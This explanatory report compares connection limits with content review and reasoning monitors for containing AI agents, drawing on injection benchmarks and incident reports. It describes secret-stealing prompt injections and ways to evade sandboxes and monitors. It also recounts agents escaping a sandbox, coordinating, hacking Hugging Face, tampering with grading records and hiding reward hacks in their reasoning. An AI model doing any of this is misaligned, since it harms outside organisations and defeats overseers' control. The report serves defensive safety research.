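Showing the approver more of the conversation made it stricter, but it still could not tell dangerous tasks from their safe counterparts. Showing it predicted effects reduced harm further but did not help it tell them apart. Showing it observed effects led it to approve fewer dangerous tasks and reject fewer safe ones, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that the earlier reviewers lacked information and would not have improved by being stricter.

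Review can also come too late. Another system in the comparison, YoloFS, shows the agent its file changes after each command and lets it undo them. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the hidden-tool tasks still ended in harm. On the broader benchmark, its harm rate was 21.2%, slightly higher than with no reviewer, partly because an agent can't take back a credential it has already sent.

Caper can safely observe a command only because the command runs in a sandbox, so this form of review depends on a connection limit. A malicious program could still evade this review by detecting the sandbox and delaying its harmful actions, or an attacker could spread one harmful change over several innocent-looking commands. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts in these ways.

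### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this text for signs of trouble. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 study from OpenAI, tested such monitors on reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without properly doing the task. In one coding exercise, the model could make its tests quit early so that its work appeared to pass. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that a monitor caught 60% of these cases from actions alone and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. The monitor could be weaker than the model it watched, as when OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor o3-mini.

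A model's written reasoning doesn't always include what influenced its answer. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, the hint appeared in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning during training, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

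Anyone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less. A monitor that recognised every admission could have caught 88.8% of the hacks at the start of training, but only 63.6% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

The run was small and not part of any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. The direction of the effect matches OpenAI's earlier finding that penalising a model's reasoning removed the talk of cheating without ending the cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the run to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

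An admission in the agent's reasoning is therefore good evidence of a problem, but finding none is only weak evidence that the agent is behaving well. A company that relies on this reasoning needs to know whether the developer penalized the model for its content during training, and should compare it with what the agent did. For this reason, Anthropic considers action classifiers and reasoning monitors complementary. Auto mode doesn't use the agent's reasoning as input, so it can block a harmful command even when the reasoning hides the motive. A reasoning monitor can catch a harmful aim stated in the reasoning while the agent's commands still look ordinary.

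### What only review can judge

The best argument for content review is that it can compare an action with its purpose. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The agent's permissions would not have prevented this, because they allowed it to assign either role. Auto mode, which reviews the agent's actions, blocked the role after comparing it with the request. Anthropic reports that auto mode also stopped Claude when it tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed.

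A company could write a rule against each of these actions after seeing it once. It would struggle to write all the rules in advance, because whether an action is acceptable depends on the task. An administrator may need the full-access role next week, and developers publish code on public sites every day. A reviewer that understands the request can allow an action when the task calls for it and refuse it otherwise.

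An agent can also cause harm without making a forbidden connection. Suppose the coding assistant submits a payment module that occasionally charges customers twice. It used only its permitted tools, wrote to the correct branch and contacted no unknown server, but the code will overcharge customers once the company puts it into use. An agent can make tests quit early and report that they passed, deceiving its user without leaving the sandbox. Even an agent with no tools can give a wrong answer about a medicine or a tax deadline. Tighter connection limits would prevent none of these harms unless the company also stopped using the agent's work.

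Of the two methods, only review can catch such harms, but it may not do so reliably. A person who reads the payment code has to understand it well enough to find the double charge, and a reviewing model may miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. Most published error rates are for dangerous commands and prompt injections. The closest evidence on deception is OpenAI's test-cheating result, where reading the model's reasoning raised the catch rate from 60% to 95%. Google found that later training can erode that advantage.

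## What do experiments show when both are set against the same attack?

Reviewers' miss rates and tool permissions' test scores mostly come from different attacks, so comparing them does not show which control works better. In 2026, several research teams tested both kinds of control against the same attacks. Connection limits usually stopped more attacks, largely because the attacks needed a destination or tool that the rules blocked. When an attack stayed within the rules, the limits did not stop it, and in one experiment a content reviewer did better. Most of these tests used small models and attacks that did not adapt to the defence.

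### A web page that steals a secret

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) built an agent around qwen2.5:7b, a small, openly available language model. The agent automatically loaded any web page the user mentioned and added its text to the model's context. In every attack run, the user asked for a summary of a page that contained an instruction to send a secret from the agent's context to an outside server. The researchers ran that server and counted an attack as successful if a request from the agent reached it.

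The experiment included 16 versions of the attack, each run 30 times. The versions differed in where the instruction appeared on the page, whether a redirect led to the page, and how complicated the instruction was. The attack succeeded in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. With the simpler instructions, it succeeded 99% of the time. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

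In 95% of the successful attacks, the user received an ordinary answer with no sign of the theft, so a reviewer who read only the final answer would have missed nearly all of them. The figure does not apply to a reviewer who reads each tool call before it runs, because the secret was sent in those calls. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the test favoured the attacker. The secret was directly in the model's context, and the standing instructions only explained how to call tools.

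The researchers then tried several defences against one of the most successful versions of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Kind of control | Model tried to send data | Data got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the standing instructions | Instruction to the model | 67% | 67% |
| Delimiters marking web text as untrusted | Instruction to the model | 100% | 100% |
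| Warning and delimiters | Instruction to the model | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | Connection limit | 100% | 0% |
| Rule against suspicious addresses | Connection limit | 83% | 0% |
| Keyword filter on requests | Content review | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text in requests | Content review | 0% | 0% |
| All of the above | Both | 0% | 0% |

The comparison shows that blocking a request works better than asking the model not to make it, since the allowlist reached 0% while the warning and delimiters together reached only 57%. It doesn't show that connection limits work better than content review, because nobody judges what the model does after the warning. The gap between 67% and 57% is only three runs, which could easily be chance, and the delimiters had no effect by themselves.

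Two defences in the table do review content, and both also ended at 0%. These results are weak evidence that the filters work until someone explains why the model tried to send the secret so rarely. It tried in all 30 runs with no defence, but in only seven with the keyword filter and in none with the other filter. Both filters act after the model has proposed a request, and nothing in the paper's description of them would alert the model, so it should have tried about as often as it did with no defence. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids certain requests when such monitoring is active, but that would require the model to have some sign of the monitoring.

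In the allowlist test, the model tried to send the secret every time, and the software blocked it because the attacker's domain was not one of the four on the list. The researchers had deliberately picked a domain that no sensible list would include. The setup also favored the rule against suspicious addresses, which blocks addresses containing certain words, because the test server's address contained one of them.

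Thirty runs are also too few to establish a rate of zero. A defence that let 10% of attacks through would still have about a 4% chance of stopping 30 in a row (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The small sample matters less for an allowlist than for the other defences, because allowlist software compares domain names and would refuse the same domain again. It remains uncertain how often a real attacker could use a permitted domain, as PromptArmor did against Claude Cowork. Lan and colleagues did not test that or measure how much legitimate work each defence would block.

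### Blocking a tool or checking for approval

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) measured lost work as well as attacks. The agent it tested helps run a company's computer network. It reads material such as support tickets, alerts, logs and chat messages, then chooses one of six simulated tools. The most powerful tool changes a device's configuration.

The benchmark has 130 scenarios. In 40, the agent does ordinary work. In 80, an attacker has planted instructions in the material, half of them crude and half disguised as plausible approvals or emergencies. In the other 10, the company has really approved a configuration change, and the agent should make it. The researchers ran three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 240 attack cases and 30 approved changes for each of the main defences.

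One defence only warned the model about untrusted text. Another was a form of content review, in which the same model judged the proposed tool call in a second pass without seeing the ticket or message. A third, which the paper calls a static allowlist, blocked the configuration tool. The last was a gate that allowed a configuration change only if the company's change records showed a current approval for that tool, device and change. When it refused a call, it substituted a safe action, such as fetching logs.

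| Defence | Unsafe actions, crude attacks | Unsafe actions, plausible attacks | Useful actions under attack | Approved changes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Warning | 13.5% | 37.8% | 72.7% | 100% |
| Review by a second pass | 5.0% | 15.0% | 84.6% | Not tested |
| Configuration tool blocked | 5.0% | 5.0% | 94.2% | 0% |
| Gate checking approval records | 0% | 0% | 99.2% | 100% |

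More plausible attacks tripled the reviewer's failure rate but made no difference to either connection limit. The reviewer's performance also varied with the model, even though the design was the same. Unsafe actions got past it in none of the cases with Llama, about 1% with Mistral and 29% with Qwen.

Blocking the configuration tool also stopped all 30 approved changes, so people would have had to make them by hand. The 12 attacks that succeeded (5%) used tools that the rule did not cover. They requested a map of the company's internal network, which the agent could still read.

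The gate avoided both problems, but its perfect score is partly a result of the test's design. None of the attacks came with a valid approval record, and the researchers assumed that attackers could not alter the records. To check the code itself, Shayoni and colleagues ran 90 further cases in which the approval data contained errors, such as the wrong device or an expired time slot. The gate refused all 90 and allowed the 10 valid versions. A company whose change records are out of date or open to tampering could not expect the same result.

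The comparison was also unfair to the reviewer, which could not see the approval records, so even an expert in its position could not have known whether the company had approved a change. Better information did improve the reviewer in Wu and colleagues' experiment with hidden harm in code. *NetInjectBench* therefore shows the value of checking a trusted record, but not whether fixed rules use that record better than a reviewer would.

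### A test in which review did better

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared several levels of tool permission with a detector for injected instructions. The experiments used Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The agent had 13 tasks and 12 tools, including email, files, a database and a control for industrial equipment. Each defence faced 156 attacks per model.

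The detector was the same model, prompted to classify text, and it worked alongside labels that marked outside text as untrusted. The weakest permissions only listed which tools the agent could use. Stricter ones checked the arguments of each tool call. The strictest allowed only what the user's task required and restricted where confidential data could go.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Harmless tasks completed, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model | Harmless tasks completed, 7B model |
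|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| Markings and detector | 10% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 78% | 67% | 99% |
| Argument checks | 9% | 68% | 22% | 95% |
| Task-based permissions | 1% | 71% | 8% | 99% |
| Task-based permissions, markings and detector | 0% | 44% | 0% | 100% |

With the larger model, the detector stopped every attack with no measurable downside, while the task-based permissions let 8% through. All of those came from a single task, in which the agent had to write a pressure report and the attacker wanted it to contain a false reading. The permissions didn't block these attacks because the agent was allowed to write the report. The list of permitted tools did far worse than the detector because most of the attacks could use a tool on the list.

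With the smaller model, the order reversed. The permissions let through only 1% of attacks, compared with 10% for the detector. The agent also completed fewer harmless tasks with the detector, while the permissions raised task completion from 50% to 71% by blocking the model's own mistakes. The permissions depended on having a rule that covered the attack, whereas the detector depended on the model's ability to recognise it.

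The researchers also simulated an attacker who keeps trying. In the simulation, every defence based on the model's judgement eventually failed, but only because the researchers had assumed that such defences weaken with each attempt. Their measurements of the larger model contradict that assumption. However, all the attacks on real models were fixed in advance, so the results do not show how well the detector would work against an attacker who had studied it.

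Rahman and Kim (*The Framing Gap*, 2026) also found that a model working as a dedicated reviewer can detect attacks it would miss while doing a task. GPT-4o leaked a secret in 40% of trials with one family of attack pages. A smaller model, whose only job was to look for instructions to disclose secrets, flagged all 80 attack pages it saw and no clean ones. The researchers had told it what to look for, so they treat its 100% detection rate as an upper limit. A destination allowlist also stopped every leak, but this result was guaranteed because the study defined a network leak as the secret reaching any site except the trusted one.

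### When the agent has to send something

Blocking a connection doesn't interfere with an agent's work if the agent never needs that connection. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, studied a coding agent that sometimes does need one, to upload a report to an approved service. An attacker's instructions might tell it to include a secret in the upload. The larger of their two main tests had 18 attack tasks and 12 harmless ones. They ran each task twice with every combination of controls, using one small local model.

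| Controls | Attack runs that caused harm | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Rules on tool calls | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox with no network | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Rules and sandbox, with approved uploads sent from outside it | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check of uploads for known secrets | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox stopped all the observed harm, but every harmless task that needed the network failed. Those tasks worked again when a program outside the sandbox delivered approved uploads, but some secrets also got out because the program checked only each upload's destination. Also checking the contents halved the remaining harm. Both remaining failures came from one task, in which the secret was in a form that the check did not detect.

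Singh and Srinivasa also compared two existing products more directly. SafeAgents scans an agent's proposed tool calls and sends some to a model to judge, while OpenShell limits what the agent's programs can reach. With SafeAgents alone, 4 of 8 attacks caused harm, and 4 more runs did not count because the judging model returned no usable verdict. With OpenShell alone, none of 12 attacks caused harm, but the agent completed only 2 of 4 harmless runs, compared with all 4 under SafeAgents.

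In another small test, the outside program accepted only one fixed public message, in a few exact forms. It rejected both attacks, but also both harmless uploads, because they represented a line break differently. A more flexible version accepted the harmless uploads and still refused the attacks. Checking for a fixed message works for a status report with known contents, but it would not work for the coding assistant, whose upload is new source code each time. Someone would have to judge that content.

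### Both controls on a live machine

Most of those experiments used small models and simulated tools. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested larger models on a real virtual machine running OpenClaw, an agent that can work with a person's files and accounts. The agent had access to test email and group chat accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The 169 attacks were attempts to steal files, forward private email, turn off the firewall, run unknown code or transfer money.

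Without the added defence, the attacks' success rate ranged from 10.7% against Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Success rates also varied widely by channel. Instructions in a public web tutorial always failed against four of the five models, while instructions in a group chat succeeded in all 15 cases against each of the five. OpenClaw's runtime passed messages from any group member to the model in the same role as messages from the agent's owner, so the model had little basis for telling them apart.

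The researchers then added a defence with two layers. The first uses fixed patterns to look for injected instructions before the model reads the text. The second checks each tool call and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. This second layer mixes the two kinds of control, since some of its rules restrict tools and destinations while others use the first layer's result or look for suspicious content. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model tested with the defence, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 27.2% to zero.

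To measure how often the defence interrupts ordinary work, Zhao and colleagues ran the defended agent on 123 ordinary tasks. The defence sent eight of the agent's 899 tool calls to a person and blocked one. Interruptions were rare, but the researchers do not report how many tasks the agent completed with and without the defence. They also note that many of the tools in these tasks fell outside their custom rules, so a company with more sensitive systems could have more interruptions.

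Three things weaken the zero as evidence. The researchers wrote seven of the rules specifically for the kinds of resources their attacks targeted, such as wallets and firewall settings. They also counted an attack as stopped when the defence sent it to a person, although the person might have approved it. Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Finally, the researchers never tested the layers separately, so the result does not show how much each layer contributed.

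### When the user gives the instruction

In all these experiments, the user's request was harmless and the attack came from elsewhere. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, by contrast, an employee pasted in the harmful prompt, and Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic comments that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

This case also defeats some connection limits. Systems such as FIDES and Prudentia trust the user's instructions, and Aljumaily and colleagues' strictest permissions depend on what the user asked for, so all of them could treat the theft as part of the task. Limits that apply no matter who made the request, such as the network and file restrictions that Anthropic recommends, would still work.

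Anthropic argues that only those limits would hold, but it does not report repeating the exercise with them in place. The claim is well supported for egress controls when the attacker's address is not on the allowlist. In the *Silent Egress* test, the model tried to send the secret in all 30 runs with the allowlist, and nothing got out. "Only" is too strong, though, because the "hard deny" rules that Claude Code's reviewer now has might also stop the theft. Nobody has published a test of those rules on the phishing prompt.

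After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The prompt had previously needed an employee to paste it, but now it could reach an agent through Slack as an indirect injection. The staff added distinctive text to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### The missing comparison

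The results show that a limit reliably stops an attack that needs something the limit blocks, even if the model is completely fooled, but they don't show that limits work better than review in general. A limit has no effect on a false report in a permitted file or a secret in a permitted upload. Reviewers can catch some of those, but their success varied far more between models than that of the best limits. The limits that performed best without blocking useful work also relied on accurate information about the task, such as an approval record.

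No published experiment uses a current leading model to compare how a strong reviewer and a realistic set of limits handle the same attacks. *Silent Egress* mainly compared an allowlist with a warning. *NetInjectBench* withheld the approval records from its reviewer, and *LivePI* tested its two layers only together. Aljumaily and colleagues came closest, but they used models far weaker than the ones companies now deploy.

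Better models make the comparison harder to run. In the July 2026 tests of Claude Code, almost no injection attempts succeeded against Claude models, even with permission checks turned off. If a model resists nearly every attack unaided, researchers cannot measure what either control adds. They would need to use attacks that still work, such as the phishing prompt, or simulate a model that an attacker fully controls, as Zhou and colleagues did.

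Such experiments would also need attackers who adapt to each defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study of twelve published defences that try to make the model itself resist or recognise injected text. Most had reported attack success near zero, but attackers who knew how the defences worked succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Researchers have mostly used fixed sets of attacks to test defences that act on tool calls. The paper starts to address this by testing Progent, the system of programmable tool permissions, against adaptive attacks. Persuasive wording should not weaken a fixed rule, but an attacker who knows the rules can look for a harmful action that they allow.

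## Can connection limits hold against highly capable agents?

A connection limit depends on the software that enforces it, and a capable agent can search that software for flaws. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked a direct connection, but the agents went through a shared service that had its own connection. Some security engineers see this as an ordinary design failure, while some AI safety researchers think that agents this capable will keep getting through whatever paths remain open. The incident shows that OpenAI's design was weak, but it doesn't show whether a stronger design would have stopped the agents.

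### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, without direct internet access. The agents installed software through an internal package service that downloaded packages from the internet. OpenAI chose this arrangement partly to reduce outside access. Many of the agents logged in to the service with the same credential.

The trouble began when agents were given tasks they had no legitimate way to finish. In May, during training, an agent that needed an unavailable file left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By late May, agents had also found a flaw in the service that gave them internet access, and they used the board to share what they had learned.

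OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at the time:

- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, along with some forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a security test whose agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
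- On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had brought the service down, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

The leaders of the July response did not know how significant the message board was, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company now accepts that it should have acted sooner on some of these early signs.

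Agents reached the internet again less than two days after the rebuilt service went online. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and they looked for the answers online. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents collected login credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online. They used these and flaws in the company's own systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, though OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems.

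### How each control performed

| Control | Status during the tests | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound network controls | On | Refused an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet |
| Separation between agents | On | Failed, because agents could write to the same package service |
| Restrictions on the package service | On, and tighter from July | Failed repeatedly, mostly through previously unknown flaws |
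| Security alerts | On | Flagged suspicious activity in June and July, but staff let the June test continue |
| Misuse classifiers, production instructions and automatic review of actions | Off | OpenAI later found that the action reviewer would have flagged many dangerous actions |
| Reasoning monitors | Off | OpenAI later estimated that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |

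The outbound controls blocked the one direct attempt to connect to the internet that OpenAI describes in detail. An agent made the attempt on 9 July after taking control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox, so the controls held even after the sandbox had failed. But one blocked attempt is not much evidence, and the same agent soon got out through the package service.

The package service undid the isolation because agents could send it requests and it could contact the internet. A server shared by two network zones creates the same risk. The package service also connected the agents to each other, since any of them could leave files there for the rest. Leaving files required only the access that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, not a flaw in the service.

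Communication between agents greatly increases the damage from a single flaw. Suppose a company carries out 1,000 test runs, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way onto the internet. The chance that at least one run succeeds is about 63%:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If 1,000 agent runs each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining internet access and can't communicate, one will gain it on average. If that agent can post instructions for the others, all 1,000 may gain it. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's agents did share methods and stolen credentials this way. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

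OpenAI had turned off its misuse classifiers so that the tests would measure the models' full abilities. That reason doesn't apply to a reasoning monitor that only alerts staff, because alerts would not have changed the scores. OpenAI explains that it had mostly used such monitors on internal coding work and had not extended them to these tests.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company was evaluating its own product, and it tested the monitors on old records after improving them with what it learned from the incident. It also gives no false alarm rate. The claim is still plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One described its attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and continued the attack.

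Paging responders earlier would have helped only if they had acted. In June, responders received an alert and correctly traced it to the agents, but let the test continue.

OpenAI also reports that its production instructions and runtime made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The warning in the *Silent Egress* experiment had far less effect, but that experiment tested a small model against an attacker's instructions, while OpenAI tested whether a model would cheat on its own initiative. OpenAI's figure comes from preliminary experiments, and even with a hundredfold reduction, some agents out of thousands could still escape.

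### Anthropic's connected tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found simpler failures, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, Claude had reached the internet and broken into the real systems of three organisations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break out of anything. Neither company noticed until the review.

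Anthropic first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. In September, after disclosing a fourth incident, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real. Either way, checking every connection before the tests would have prevented the break-ins.

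Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes milder cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its page-fetching tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact but cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). According to Europa Press's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the cut applies until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic replaced a partial limit, which its model had worked around, with a complete one. The earlier incidents show that it will also need to verify that the connection is closed.

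### The case for ordinary failure

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) argues that sound design would have contained OpenAI's agents. According to Horatau, OpenAI put agents trained to find security flaws into an environment not built to hold hostile code. Every agent could reach one shared component with network access, which Horatau considers a classic isolation failure. Browser makers have dealt with similar problems for decades. They assume an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring around it.

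Several details support this view. The message board did not depend on any flaw, and OpenAI's staff had seen it weeks before the break-in. When OpenAI rebuilt the package service, it left it connected to both the agents and the internet. The first cleanup left behind material that a different internal model used on 19 July to regain administrator access. Horatau concludes that the agents' achievements depended on both the model and its environment, so they are a poor measure of the model's ability alone.

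Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, also criticizes OpenAI's security work in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), which mostly tries to assess other people's arguments. He calls the July repair a "band-aid" and says OpenAI left a publicly known flaw unpatched in the underlying operating system. On 19 July, agents used a published flaw of this kind to take over a machine and move further into OpenAI's network. Installing security patches promptly is routine work, so this part of the incident does not show that agents can defeat a well-maintained system.

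### The case that better sandboxes are not enough

Green's account also contains evidence that connection limits can fail. He describes the package service as the agents' only permitted way out of their network. In effect, OpenAI had an allowlist with a single entry, and the agents still got through it in July using flaws that nobody had known about, so reviewing the list beforehand would not have revealed them.

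Green also notes that agents were still getting out in September, after OpenAI had begun strengthening its defences. Late that month, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model after discovering that an agent had used name lookups to reach a remote chatbot. This case is consistent with Horatau's argument, because name lookups were already a known way out of a sandbox. But it also shows that a company has many connections to find and close, and can miss one even when it is looking for them.

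Ajeya Cotra was one of three investigators behind *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. She told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She argues that a company can strengthen its sandboxes today, but its agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they still have a motive to cheat, will search the new sandboxes for flaws too. She wants researchers, companies and governments to agree on standards that would remove that motive.

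The agents' persistence supports her concern. Most of them already had the correct answer to their task, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring system would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the extra work did not improve their scores. Cotra's team had only six days and focused on one week in July. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, including one that had taken part in the hack. The team doesn't think that agent deceived them but can't rule it out.

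Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, similarly objects in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI treats the problem as "mostly prosaic". Mowshowitz also criticises the company for including almost none of the models' actual reasoning in its technical report. The omission makes it harder for outsiders to check OpenAI's claim about what its monitors would have flagged.

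Some researchers accept that ordinary isolation is inadequate but think better isolation is possible. Before the incident, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) warned in *Guillotine* that a rogue AI might study the software and hardware that contain it to subvert them later. They propose a new kind of hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) with isolation mechanisms designed to contain such an AI.

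### How far each argument reaches

Horatau has the better explanation of what happened in July. A design without the shared service would have removed the message board and the route the agents used. An agent can't exploit unknown flaws in a service if it has no connection to it.

That argument is strongest for tests, where a company can often copy everything an agent needs into the sandbox and then close every connection. Cotra's concern applies more to agents in daily use. The coding assistant, for example, has to submit its code somewhere, and a flaw in the receiving service could give it more access than the company intended. A company can reduce the number of such paths but usually can't remove all of them.

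Relying more on alignment and monitoring is also difficult. Some of OpenAI's agents recognised the hacking as wrong and refused to join, but others using the same model went ahead. Thousands of agents were sharing their discoveries, so OpenAI would have needed nearly all of them to refuse. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but dropped them after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

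Monitoring also needs protection from the agents it monitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI also found that some models had tried to erase or alter records of their work to fool automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. But an agent with enough access could tamper with those logs too, so reliable monitoring depends partly on limits that keep agents out of the monitoring systems.

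### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment in July. Its new design runs high-risk code in virtual machines, with one layer of network isolation around the sandbox and an independent layer around the wider group of machines. High-risk agents may not reach the internet directly or through another service. If a task needs web material, they may use only a service that supplies stored copies.

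This last exception deserves scrutiny because the package service was also meant to give agents limited access to outside material. A similar problem arose with an earlier web cache in May, when agents in an unrelated experiment used it to create a repository on Hugging Face, although it was meant to let them read internet content. Whether the new service is safer depends on what agents can make it send, and to whom.

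OpenAI has also strengthened content review. It now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluation that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, responders have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the staff who investigated the June alert would probably have had to stop the test.

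Anthropic promised more continuous monitoring of its test records and stricter checks on outside testing companies. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another measure, a classifier that reviews tool calls during tests and blocks apparent escape attempts before they run. Checks on a testing company might have found the open connection, while the classifier could stop an agent from using a connection that everyone had missed.

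### Tests that could settle the dispute

The most informative experiment would place strong agents in environments that differ only in their connections. One group would have a shared package service with internet access. The other would have the same packages copied into each sandbox beforehand, with no shared service and no permitted route out. Both groups would get tasks like those in ExploitGym that no model had solved, to give them a similar incentive to cheat. Researchers could surround both environments with an imitation of the internet so that an escape would not harm anyone.

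If agents escaped only from the first environment, that would strongly support Horatau's explanation. If they also escaped from the second by attacking the virtual machine or the hardware, better network design would not be enough. Researchers would then need to find out whether stronger isolation, such as *Guillotine*, could contain them.

If 1,000 independent runs produced no escapes, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would produce more than 400 escapes over as many runs as Anthropic reviewed. The result would also apply only to the models tested and the time they had, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment as models improved.

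Reasoning monitors need a separate test, with the monitor fixed before the agents start. Researchers would record how early it raised an alarm, how often it raised false ones and whether staff stopped the run. OpenAI's estimate covers only how early an alarm would come, for an incident the company had already studied. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to attack its research environments. Published results, including the failures, would show how well its new connection limits hold against an agent trying to defeat them.

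## What does it cost to keep restrictions in place, and who sets them?

For as long as an agent runs, someone has to find out what each task requires, update the connection limits as the work changes, and deal with tasks that fail because the agent could not reach something. In return, the agent can work with fewer interruptions. Anthropic's staff saw 84% fewer permission prompts once Claude Code's commands ran in a sandbox. A company gets that benefit safely only if the right people set the limits and someone checks that the limits work.

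### Finding out what a task needs

An agent with a fixed task is fairly easy to restrict. The invoice agent in Microsoft's example needs two services, so its policy has two entries. Imam recommends starting with exact hostnames instead of broad wildcards (patterns that match many sites), so that a reviewer can see what the policy permits.

The coding assistant's list takes more work to maintain. It covers the documentation site for one library, and when a developer asks the assistant to use another library next month, that library's documentation will be on a site nobody has approved.

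An open-ended research agent is even harder to restrict. If a manager asks an agent to find new suppliers for a part and compare their prices, nobody can list the sites it needs until it has searched for them. In a draft NIST paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

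Small gaps in a list matter more when a task needs many sites. Suppose each site an agent needs has a 95% chance of being on the list, independently of the others. The chance that the list covers the whole task is:

- Invoice agent, 2 sites: 0.95² ≈ 90%
- Research agent, 30 sites: 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%
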